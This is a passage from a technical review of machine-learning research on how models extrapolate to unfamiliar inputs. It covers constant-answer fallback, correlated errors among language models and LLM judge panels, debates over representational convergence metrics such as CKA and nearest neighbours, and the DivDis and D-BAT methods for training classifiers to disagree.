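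For a classifier trained in the usual way, the optimal constant solution is the frequency of each label in the training data. If 60% of the training photographs show cows and 40% show camels, the optimal constant solution is a 60% probability of "cow" and a 40% probability of "camel". For a network trained to estimate people's ages by minimising squared error, it is the average age in the training data.

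Kang and colleagues tested the idea on eight datasets of images and text, with three ways of measuring training error and with both convolutional networks and transformers. To measure how unfamiliar a new dataset was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The score was 0.5 if the two were indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separated them perfectly. The network's predictions were generally closer to the optimal constant when the score was higher.

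Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds constants called biases. Under the proposed mechanism, the trained weights respond strongly only to the few directions in which the representations of familiar inputs lie. An unfamiliar input's representation lies partly outside those directions, so the multiplication produces a weaker signal, and the loss accumulates from layer to layer. If each of five layers passed on half as much of the signal as it would for a familiar input, only about 3% would reach the output.

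The biases do not depend on the input, so they determine more of the output as the signal fades. When Kang and colleagues replaced the signal at a late layer with zeros, so that only the biases determined the output, the result was close to the optimal constant. They also proved that training a simplified class of deep networks leads to weights that respond to only a very narrow range of directions, so a representation outside that range has little effect on the output.

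Two networks that have fallen back in this way will agree only because they saw the same proportion of each class in training. If 60% of the training pictures showed cows, both networks would label every sufficiently strange picture "cow", even a picture of a train, and they would agree on 100% of such pictures. Edamadaka and colleagues' models of matter behaved similarly when their representations of unfamiliar structures collapsed.

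If the training data contained equal numbers of cows and camels, both networks would instead give each label a probability near 50%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them would be close to zero, which looks like strong agreement. But a small remaining signal would determine each network's top label, and the two labels might match no more often than two coin flips. ImageNet's classes are roughly equal in size, so class imbalance alone is unlikely to explain the identical wrong labels on ObjectNet.

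Fallback can be harmless, because a developer can choose the constant answer. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action: +1 for the right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the best constant policy is to abstain. These networks abstained more often as the images became noisier. Standard classifiers almost never abstained, because abstaining had never been a correct answer in their training.

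Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. When they altered handwritten digits to fool a network, its outputs moved further from the constant. The alterations had produced representations that matched the weights unusually well, which strengthened the signal. Networks trained to estimate age from photographs of faces showed a similar effect, guessing higher ages as speckled noise increased. The researchers suspect that these networks had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Two such networks might agree that a noisy photograph shows an old person because both relied on the same misleading cue. No rule yet predicts which kinds of unfamiliar input lead to the constant answer.

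### How often language models make the same mistake

Language models from different companies share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong:

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
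| Same wrong option | 42% | 60% |
| If wrong models chose at random | 13% | 33% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face exceeded the random rate, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm. The random rate is a low standard, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even two students who had never met would tend to choose the same ones.

The study then compared pairs of models to find what made shared errors more common. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer was associated with an increase of 6.6 percentage points in the rate of identical wrong answers, and sharing a base architecture with an increase of 7.6 points. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across different developers and architectures. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers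 knew of no public link between them. Different brand names are therefore poor evidence that two models are independent.

Goel and colleagues found the same relationship between capability and shared errors using CAPA, a measure that adapts error consistency to multiple-choice questions. CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives each option. The observed agreement is the chance that two models would match if each drew an answer from its own probabilities. The expected agreement assumes that the models are independent and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. CAPA combines the two with the same formula as error consistency.

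Suppose two models each put all their probability on one answer per question and are right on 70% of questions with four options. They are both right on 60% and give the same wrong answer on 15%, so they agree on 75%. Independent models would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 × ⅓ = 52%. The score is (0.75 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.48.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity scores rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so difficulty explained little of the trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Tests of Mamba models, which use an alternative to the usual transformer architecture, gave little evidence that changing the architecture alone would make errors more diverse.

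Mistakes in the answer key may account for some of the trend. Two models that knew every answer would score 94% on a test whose key was wrong on 6% of questions, and if each question had one true answer, their recorded errors would all match. As models improve, a growing share of their recorded errors comes from the key. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that re-annotation flagged 6.25% of 5,984 questions from MMLU, the benchmark behind the Helm figures. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions from MMLU-Pro, MMLU's successor, on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" option. In six of them, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. But such near-unanimous cases are rare, and the key was right on most of the questions that every model missed.

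Mistakes in the answer key cannot explain all shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on Fermi estimates, rough calculations of quantities that are hard to look up. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.59. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average shared error by about 5%.

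### What agreement is worth when errors are correlated

A standard formula converts correlated opinions into an equivalent number of independent ones. If n models have an average error correlation of ρ, their effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten models with uncorrelated errors give ten independent estimates, but thirty Fermi estimates from different models whose errors have a correlation of 0.59 are equivalent to only about 1.65 independent ones. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, no matter how many models are added.

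*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority opinion of 100 people served as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were right on 290 of these, or 90.9%. Independent models of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99% of the items they all agreed on. Unanimity was still informative, since the majority vote was right on only 72.0% of all items.

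The remaining 29 items are examples of what *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls the shared-error floor, where every model gives the same wrong answer and no measure of agreement can detect the error. Kohli found that shared difficulty accounted for only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters on these items. The models were also biased toward answering "contradiction". It was the correct answer for 16.5% of items, but choosing it wrongly accounted for 51% of the confusions on items that all nine models missed. Some of these items may be debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many that people disagreed on.

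Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the formula, the three models count as 1.4 independent models. If two models are each wrong on 8% of items, they would both be wrong on 0.64% of items if their errors were independent, but on about 4.8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Hossain and colleagues found that joint errors occurred 7.7 times as often as they would if errors were independent.

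The effective number measures how independent the evidence is, not how good it is. A weak model can raise it by making independent errors, even if it adds little knowledge. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five smaller open ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8, but the group's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

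Some measures also exaggerate the dependence. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three older models that forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so every model's error includes the same outcome. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, even without any specific beliefs about the questions. All three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is stronger evidence of a shared bias.

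The models may have inherited this bias from text that people wrote. In Spiro's data, human forecasters' average errors in five subject areas already followed a similar pattern before the release of ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.87 with the models' errors. But five areas are too few to establish the source of the bias, and the correlation narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

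### Testing for a common cause

Researchers can test whether models agree because of a shared bias by changing the suspected cause and checking whether the models still agree. For the cow and camel classifiers, the suspected cause is the background, so a developer could train one network with images of cows on grass and camels on sand, and another with images of cows in snow and camels on tarmac, then show both networks cows on sand. The networks should still agree if they recognise the animal, but if they rely on the background, they no longer have a common reason to answer "camel".

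The developer would first need to check that both networks do well on their own familiar photographs, because a badly trained network could disagree for unrelated reasons. Counting identical wrong answers separately also helps, because overall agreement changes with accuracy. To test whether the networks fall back on a constant answer, the developer could change the proportion of cows in one network's training data. If that network's answers to strange pictures follow the new proportion, the earlier agreement probably came from the label frequencies. For reward models, which score other models' outputs, an obvious test would be to vary whether they share a pretraining run.

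Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, used this approach on 24 language models. Some groups of multiple-choice questions tended to be answered correctly or incorrectly together, which might mean they required the same missing knowledge. Ali rotated the answer options so that the same content appeared under different letters. The strongest pattern beyond general skill followed the letter rather than the question, so a preference for certain letters had looked like a gap in knowledge. Most of this pattern came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

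In another case, removing the suspected cause, a shared formal language, eliminated only part of the shared error. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) compared formal specifications that language models had written for programming tasks. When two specifications in the same formal language were both wrong, they had the same wrong meaning in 25.2% of cases on one benchmark and 10.1% on another. For pairs in two different languages, the rates were 21.9% and 5.7%. Sharing a language thus accounted for about 13% of the identical errors on the first benchmark and 43% on the second. The rest must have other causes, such as a shared misreading of the task.

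Hossain and colleagues tested several possible causes of shared errors but did not find the main one. The smaller models still shared errors when they came from different families or received different styles of prompt. Two copies of a model trained with different seeds had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, higher than the average of 0.24 between different models. Further training with reinforcement learning slightly reduced the correlation, from 0.174 to 0.153, so it alone does not seem to explain why the leading models' errors are so similar. Adjusting for item difficulty also made little difference.

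Few outsiders can retrain a leading model, but they can compare models whose outputs suggest that they work differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured the similarity of 38 models' responses to open-ended prompts by compressing them in pairs. Two texts compress better together when they share patterns, and they corrected for how often each character occurred. On ten separate benchmarks, they then measured how much more often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer than chance and the appeal of particular wrong options would predict. This excess was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar outputs and 0.086 for those with the least similar. Differences in what the responses meant had almost no relationship with shared errors. The study is observational, so it does not show that choosing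 dissimilar models would improve a panel's answers.

If models still agree after such a test, their agreement is better evidence of shared understanding, but only with respect to the causes of agreement that the test changed. Models from different developers still share much of their training text, and models with different architectures may still share a preference for simple features. If every available model learned from text with the same misconception, they could all still agree on it whatever the prompt, seed or design. Detecting that error would take evidence from outside the models, such as a measurement or a correctly labelled example.

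## Whether similar internal representations mean similar extrapolation

Two models' internal representations might show why the models agree, which matching outputs alone do not. A network computes its answer to any input, familiar or novel, from its representation of that input, so two networks that represented all inputs alike and used those representations in the same way would extrapolate alike. However, researchers usually measure similarity only on familiar inputs, and networks can use similar representations differently.

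### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues hypothesize that neural networks with different objectives, data and modalities (kinds of data, such as images or text) "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". They call this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. The training data are the shadows, and the networks are supposed to recover the world that casts them.

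Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best one, and networks tend to find simple solutions. They also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world. The derivation concerns contrastive learners, which learn to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs that did not. In the best such representation, the similarity of two observations a and b equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

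PMI(a, b) = ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If every image and every sentence corresponded to exactly one event in the world, these probabilities would be the same for images as for text. An image model and a language model would therefore learn the same table of similarities. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the real correspondence is less exact, because some sentences, such as a statement of belief in the freedom of speech, express ideas that no image conveys.

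The formula also shows why convergence may not help with novel inputs. Suppose cows and grass each have a probability of 10% and occur together 8% of the time. Their PMI is ln(0.08 / 0.01), or about 2.1. In a region where they occur together only by chance, it is 0. The table of similarities therefore depends on the distribution the observations came from. Two learners that converged perfectly on data from green pastures would both associate cows with grass, and both would still apply that association to cows in the desert.

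### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues measured the similarity of two models' representations by mutual nearest neighbours. For each input, they found the k inputs that one model represents most similarly to it, did the same for the other model, and calculated the share of neighbours common to both lists. The score is the average share over all inputs.

In a small example, two models each represent five photographs by a single number, and k is 1:

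| Photograph | Position in model 1 | Position in model 2 | Nearest in model 1 | Nearest in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 0 | 0 | horse | camel |
| Horse | 1 | 2.5 | cow | camel |
| Camel | 3 | 1 | horse | cow |
| Car | 10 | 10 | van | van |
| Van | 11 | 11 | car | car |

The nearest neighbours match for two of the five photographs, so the score is 0.4. Unrelated models would score 1/4 on average, which is k divided by the number of other inputs.

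The score does not measure how far apart the inputs are. If model 1 placed the car at 100 and the van at 101, every nearest neighbour would stay the same. The score also does not cover inputs outside the test. Two models with a perfect score on the five photographs could still disagree about a new photograph of a van with a large picture of a cow on its side. One model could place it among the animals and the other among the vehicles.

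Huh and colleagues compared image models with language models using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each pair, they compared the image's 10 nearest neighbours in the vision model with the caption's 10 nearest neighbours in the language model. More capable language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, or an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of 10. Chance would give 10/1,023, or about 0.01. The overlap is therefore above chance but small, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a genuine difference.

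### The dispute over the metric

Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how similar each pair of inputs is in one model with how similar the same pair is in the other. It includes distant pairs as well as neighbours, and runs from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend with CKA. They preferred to compare nearest neighbours, partly because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

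Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that models' width and depth can both inflate similarity scores. Width is the number of values in each representation. With a limited number of test inputs, even unrelated representations have a positive CKA, which grows with width. Depth matters because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model have 768 pairs of layers, so the best score will be high partly by luck.

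Their correction estimates what chance alone would produce. They shuffle the inputs of one model, so that images no longer go with their own captions, and recompute the score many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. The threshold τ is a level that unrelated representations would exceed only 5% of the time. If the real score s is above τ, the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

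and otherwise it is zero.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for nearest-neighbour similarity stayed near 0.85. As language models became more capable, their representations matched those of vision models more closely in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart even close neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

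Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) object in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the calibration can remove a real trend. CKA's chance level differs between layers because it is roughly the number of directions in which a layer's representations effectively vary, divided by the number of test inputs. With 1,024 inputs, the chance level is about 0.20 for 200 directions and 0.39 for 400.

Suppose a small model's best match with a vision model has a CKA of 0.40, and a large model's has a CKA of 0.50. If their thresholds are 0.20 and 0.39, the calibrated scores are 0.25 and 0.18, so the large model looks less similar after calibration. But the layers with the highest chance level set the threshold, and they may not be the layers that produced the best match. If the matching layers had a chance level of 0.10 in both models, the scores would be 0.33 and 0.44, and the large model would still look more similar.

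Shi and colleagues found such a reversal in the LLaMA-1 family of language models, where calibration changed the trend with size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared layers fixed in advance, using the same preprocessing as Huh and colleagues, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its original direction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

The neighbour results depend on scale too. According to Shi and colleagues, *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the overlap between vision and language models collapses on much larger test sets if k, the number of neighbours compared, stays the same. The ten nearest images are the closest 1% of 1,024 but the closest 0.001% of a million, so the comparison becomes much finer. If k grows with the test set, the overlap stays roughly stable. The models therefore share coarse groupings more than fine distinctions.

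### Why neighbourhoods match, and what they leave open

In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) propose an explanation for how models could share neighbours but not distances. They treat a representation as a sum of vectors, one for each attribute of the object, plus noise. If two models represent the same attributes, objects with many attributes in common will be neighbours in both. But if one model gives more weight to colour and the other to size, the distances between objects will differ.

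On this account, noise should be greater for inputs that were rare in training. Bangachev and colleagues tested this on common English words and found that language models and text-embedding models (which turn whole texts into vectors) had more similar representations of the more frequent words. The results are consistent with noise that is inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word 100 times rarer would have ten times the noise. The researchers expect hardly any similarity on inputs far outside the training distribution, but their word-frequency test covers only rare inputs, not impossible ones.

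Even a perfect match would not show what the representations stand for. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply to machine learning a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. A certain brain state might usually be caused by a dog, but sometimes by a horse in poor light. Correlation alone cannot explain why the state means "dog" and not "dog or horse in poor light", because the state correlates with both.

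The cow photographs pose the same problem. An internal state that is active for every cow on grass could represent the cow, the grass or the combination. Landau and Keren favour theories in which the meaning of a state depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it. Deciding among these three interpretations would then require studying how later layers use the state, as well as which inputs activate it.

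### Nearly equal outputs from dissimilar representations

If outputs determined representations, agreement in outputs would be evidence of similar internals. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, examine this for a large class of models that includes GPT-style language models and ordinary classifiers. Such a model computes a vector f(x) for the input x and has a vector g(y) for each possible label or next token y. The probability of y is proportional to

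exp(f(x) · g(y))

where the dot product is largest when the two vectors are long and point the same way.

By a known theorem, if two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input and label, and their vectors span the whole space, their representations differ only by an invertible linear transformation. This is a strong constraint, but the two models can still place different inputs closest together. Suppose one model places a cow at (0, 0), a horse at (1, 0) and a camel at (0, 2), so the horse is nearest to the cow. A second model multiplies the first coordinate by 3, which moves the horse to (3, 0) and makes the camel nearest. If the first coordinate of each label vector is divided by 3 to compensate, the two models' outputs are identical.

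Shi and colleagues prove that more data does not necessarily remove such differences. They use a simple linear network that compresses and reconstructs its inputs. Under idealised training, the starting weights determine how much the representation is stretched in each direction, however many examples it is trained on. Penalising large weights removes the difference between runs.

Nielsen and colleagues show that nearly equal outputs guarantee much less than equal ones. Their construction moves the labels around while keeping each input close to its own label. In a version with two dimensions, four label vectors of length ρ point in four directions, and every photograph has a vector of length 1 in the direction of its correct label:

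| Direction | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | cow | cow |
| Up | horse | camel |
| Left | camel | horse |
| Down | car | car |

Model 2 swaps the positions that horses and camels have in model 1, moving both the labels and the photographs. No linear transformation turns one arrangement into the other, because cows and camels point in opposite directions in model 1 but are at right angles in model 2, and a linear transformation would keep them opposite.

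Both models give every photograph the same correct label with the same probability. They differ only in how they divide the small remaining probability among the wrong labels, and that remainder shrinks as the label vectors get longer:

| Length ρ | Probability of the correct label | Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77.6% | 0.18 |
| 5 | 98.7% | 0.033 |
| 10 | 99.99% | 0.0005 |

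The photographs' vectors never change, so the representations stay just as dissimilar while the outputs become almost identical. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can therefore get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible training error even when no linear transformation relates their representations.

The hidden difference can change what the models predict for a novel input. Suppose a new picture shows an animal that looks half cow and half horse, and each model represents it with the vector midway between its cow and horse vectors. With ρ = 10, model 1 gives "cow" and "horse" about 50% each. In model 2, the cow and horse vectors are opposite, so their midpoint is zero and all four labels get 25%.

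Nielsen and colleagues found that some networks trained on CIFAR-10 assigned high probability to the same labels but had quite different representations, apparently because of a mechanism like the one in the proof.

They also define a stricter distance between outputs, based on the logarithms of the probabilities, and prove that models close by this distance must have similar representations. This distance reflects differences that barely affect the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With ρ = 10, model 1 assigns a photograph of a cow about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being a horse, and model 2 assigns it about 1 in 485 million. A test that records only each model's top answer would not detect this difference. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer by the stricter distance and had more similar representations, so larger models may meet the proof's condition more often.

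### Similar representations with different answers

Similar internal representations also don't guarantee similar extrapolation, because models may encode a question in similar ways and then process it differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* provides evidence from language models answering questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. For each model, the researchers found the first layer from which a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The models' average CKA was 0.875 up to that point and 0.274 after it.

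Two models' internal representations were more similar when the models gave different answers (average CKA 0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906). Similarity was also higher on problems that most models failed (0.897) than on those most of them solved (0.830). Mathematics was an exception to this second pattern, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. The researchers suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to use similar ones.

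The researchers also tested whether models use the information they share. A classifier trained on one model's representations was 66% accurate at predicting whether another model would be right, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When the researchers removed this information from a model, only 1.5% of its answers changed, or 5.5% in a test with more problems. The models therefore shared a little information about correctness and hardly used it. This fits Landau and Keren's argument that a representation's meaning depends on its use.

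Another problem is that training made the models less similar. Untrained networks had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. They also shared 59.2% of their nearest neighbours, compared with 43.5% for trained networks and less than 1% expected by chance.

Gröger and colleagues' calibration would not remove this similarity. Shuffling estimates the score that unrelated representations would get, but two untrained networks given the same text are related through their shared input and similar architecture. Showing that models learned a common structure therefore also requires a comparison with untrained networks. This comparison matters less for images and captions, because an untrained vision network is unlikely to group images the way an untrained language network groups their captions.

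The exact CKA figures may be unreliable. The average of 0.612 for trained models is hard to reconcile with the 0.83 to 0.90 in the comparison by difficulty. That comparison also used only about 200 problems in each group, so width may have inflated the scores. However, neighbour overlap, which width affects much less, was also higher on the hard problems (0.645 against 0.584).

### Familiar materials and unfamiliar molecules

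The most direct test of whether models' representations remain similar on novel inputs is Edamadaka and colleagues' study of 59 scientific models. Some take the three-dimensional positions of atoms as input, others take proteins or molecules written as strings of characters, and a few are general language models. The researchers recorded each model's last internal layer for up to 50,000 structures from each dataset.

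The familiar inputs were materials from the OMat24 dataset, because most of the models that use atomic positions had trained on it. The unfamiliar inputs were molecules from another dataset, OMol25. Several models' internal representations of these molecules were far from their representations of the materials, and one model that the researchers examined predicted the molecules' energies less accurately. However, the molecules were not new to every model, since some, such as the UMA models, had trained on both kinds of data.

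On familiar materials, models that predicted energies more accurately had internal representations more similar to those of the best model, UMA Medium. Weak models differed from one another as well as from the good ones. Training data affected similarity more than architecture did. For example, an eSEN model trained on OMat24 was more like an EqV2 model trained on the same data than like an eSEN model trained on other data.

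On the unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models collapsed onto similar low-information representations. The models now grouped by architecture and no longer by training data, which suggests that their inductive biases became the main influence where the data did not constrain them.

Local similarity was lower on the molecules than on the materials, but global similarity was higher. The local measure was a variant of CKA restricted to near neighbours. The global measure was distance correlation, which compares all pairwise distances.

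For example, suppose two models retain only the size of ten molecules. Both place the five small molecules near 0 and the five large ones near 100, with tiny arbitrary differences within each group. In both models, distances are close to 0 within a group and close to 100 between groups, so the global score is almost perfect. But each molecule's nearest neighbour depends on the arbitrary differences, so the two models would agree on it only a quarter of the time. On familiar inputs, good models retain finer details that they share, so their neighbours match more often. Their distances may match less well, because each model also retains details that the other does not.

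A high global score on novel inputs therefore needs checking against a local score and a measure of performance. The collapse did not appear in the estimated number of dimensions needed to describe the representations, which was about ten for both datasets. So the models still distinguished the molecules in various ways, but missed features that matter for their chemistry.

Similarity still tracked performance on some unfamiliar inputs. Edamadaka and colleagues also tested small molecules from the QM9 dataset, which they also treat as unfamiliar. Models that predicted these molecules' energies more accurately were again more similar to the best model, even by the global measure. How far an input lies from the training data seems to matter, as well as whether it lies outside that data.

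Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* that architecture also limited convergence. They trained networks to predict what happens next in five simulated environments, including a maze and an object-pushing task, using visual input from different pretrained vision models. As training continued, the networks whose vision models were transformers mostly came to share more neighbours with a reference network. The network with a convolutional vision model (ResNet) remained far from the reference. It was also the worst at planning in most environments, so its architecture may not be the only reason for the gap. The main comparisons used the environments in which the networks had trained, so they don't show whether the networks that converged would also make similar predictions in a new environment.

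### Predicting novel behaviour from internals

Comparing models' internal representations would be most useful if it could show, from familiar data alone, which models will behave differently on novel inputs. Edamadaka and colleagues describe one suggestive case. MACE-OFF predicted energies well on QM9, but its representations were unlike those of the other strong models. On a broader and more varied set of molecules, it performed much worse than Orb V3, whose representations did resemble theirs. Unusual representations in a model that does well on familiar data may therefore be a sign that it will not generalise, but the researchers noticed this pattern after the fact and in only one model.

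The 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues trained allow a more careful test, because their accuracy was nearly equal on familiar sentence pairs but varied widely on pairs with subject and object exchanged. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) describes 2022 work in which Juneja and colleagues sorted the copies by loss-landscape basin. In a loss landscape, each point is a setting of the weights, and its height is the training error. Two models are in the same basin if a path between them stays low. The copies that generalised were in one basin, and those that relied on the word-overlap shortcut were in another.

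Brown and colleagues then looked for the difference inside the networks by joining the early layers of one copy to the later layers of another, using the ten copies that did best on the exchanged pairs and the ten that did worst. They tested these combinations on familiar sentence pairs. Combinations from within one group were almost as accurate as the originals, but accuracy fell significantly when the copies came from different groups and the first supplied more than three quarters of the layers. CKA on familiar data also distinguished the groups in these later layers. The two groups thus processed sentences similarly in the early layers and diverged near the end.

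The familiar data in this study did contain evidence of how the models would extrapolate, although the models' accuracy on those data did not reveal it. But Brown and colleagues compared only the best and worst tenth of the copies, ranked by their scores on the novel pairs. They did not try to sort all 100 copies using the internal measurements alone. A failed combination also shows only that two copies differ, so at least one of them must still be tested on novel inputs to find out which one generalises.

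The method also relied on the copies' shared pretrained weights, which probably kept their internal features in the same order. Two separately pretrained networks could have the same features in a different order, and joining their layers directly would then fail even if the networks extrapolated the same way. Researchers can train a small connecting layer to translate between such networks, but a layer that works on familiar inputs could still mistranslate novel ones.

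## Training models to disagree in order to expose ambiguity

Networks trained from different seeds may all rely on the same simple cue, such as the background behind a cow or a camel, and their agreement then hides that another rule also fits the training data. Some researchers therefore deliberately train models that fit all the labelled data but give different answers on unlabelled novel inputs. If they find such models, the labelled data do not determine the answers on those inputs.

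Lee and colleagues compared an ordinary ensemble with a pair of classifiers trained to disagree. They used Waterbirds, a collection of photographs of waterbirds and land birds against water or land backgrounds, and kept only the training pictures in which the bird matched the background. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background it handles worst. An ensemble of two independently trained networks scored 34.8%, and using a few labels to pick the better of the two raised this only to 36.0%. The better of the two classifiers trained to disagree, also chosen using a few labels, scored 82.4%.

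### How DivDis trains its heads

The DivDis method needs labelled familiar inputs and unlabelled novel ones. The unlabelled inputs make the search among classifiers manageable, because any two classifiers that label all of them identically count as one.

DivDis uses a single network with several output layers, called heads. The heads share the layers that extract features from a picture, but each produces its own label. Training minimises a weighted sum of three quantities:

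1. **The error on labelled data.** Every head has to label the familiar pictures correctly.
2. **The mutual information between heads on unlabelled data.** This measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's.
3. **A penalty on label frequencies.** This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the shares of labels that a head gives to the unlabelled pictures and the shares that the developer expects.

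For two heads, let p(a, b) be the share of unlabelled pictures to which the first head gives label a and the second gives label b. The mutual information is

MI = Σ p(a, b) ln [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

It is zero when the two heads' answers are statistically independent. Suppose that the unlabelled collection contains equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand, and that the first head goes by the background. The penalties for four possible second heads are:

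| Second head's answers on the unlabelled pictures | Agreement with the first head | Mutual information | Label-frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first head's | 100% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Opposite of the first head's | 0% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Correct for the animal | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| "Cow" every time | 50% | 0 | 0.69 |

Only the head that recognises the animal avoids both penalties. DivDis needs the third quantity because a head that always gives the same answer (last row) is independent of every other head but has learned nothing useful about the new pictures.

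The second row shows why Lee and colleagues chose independence over plain opposition. A head that reverses the first head's answers on every unlabelled picture disagrees with it as much as possible, but relies on the same feature. It can still label the training pictures correctly if the network can tell the two sets of pictures apart, for example because a different camera took the unlabelled ones. Mutual information is as high for complete opposition as for complete agreement, so DivDis penalises both.

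### Choosing between the heads

After training, the developer must find out which head follows the intended rule. DivDis ranks the unlabelled pictures by how much the heads' predictions differ, and a person labels the few at the top. The developer then keeps the head that is most accurate on these. For the cow and camel classifiers, the top pictures would all show cows on sand or camels on grass. Labelling random pictures also works, but half of them would show a familiar combination that both heads classify correctly.

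Sometimes a person can choose between the heads without new labels. Lee and colleagues trained two heads on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, with zeros always next to cars and ones next to trucks. Highlighting the pixels behind each prediction showed that one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle, although both gave the same label. Someone who knows the task is to recognise vehicles can choose the right head from a single training image.

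On the standard version of Waterbirds, where some training pictures break the pattern, DivDis's advantage depends on how the developer tunes the training settings. When Lee and colleagues tuned them by average accuracy, which does not require knowing each picture's background, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 81.0%, compared with 62.5% for the best of three earlier methods. When they tuned them by worst-group accuracy, the best earlier method was slightly ahead on Waterbirds, at 86.7% to 85.6%, and far ahead on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, at 81.1% to 55.0%. DivDis therefore helps most when nobody has recorded which cue might mislead the model.

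The gain is larger when the misleading cue matches the label in every training picture. On versions of Waterbirds and CelebA with this property, DivDis with 4 labelled novel pictures had higher worst-group accuracy than two other methods with 128. One of these methods added the labelled pictures to the training data, and the other used them to retrain the network's last layer. The comparison somewhat favours DivDis, since neither of the other methods could learn from the unlabelled pictures.

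DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy on Camelyon17 tissue scans from a new hospital, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled scans.

### Training one model after another

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method called D-BAT at about the same time. It trains separate networks in sequence. The first learns from the labelled data in the usual way. The second learns from the same data, but also incurs a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled novel inputs. If the two networks give "cow" the probabilities p and q, the penalty for that picture is

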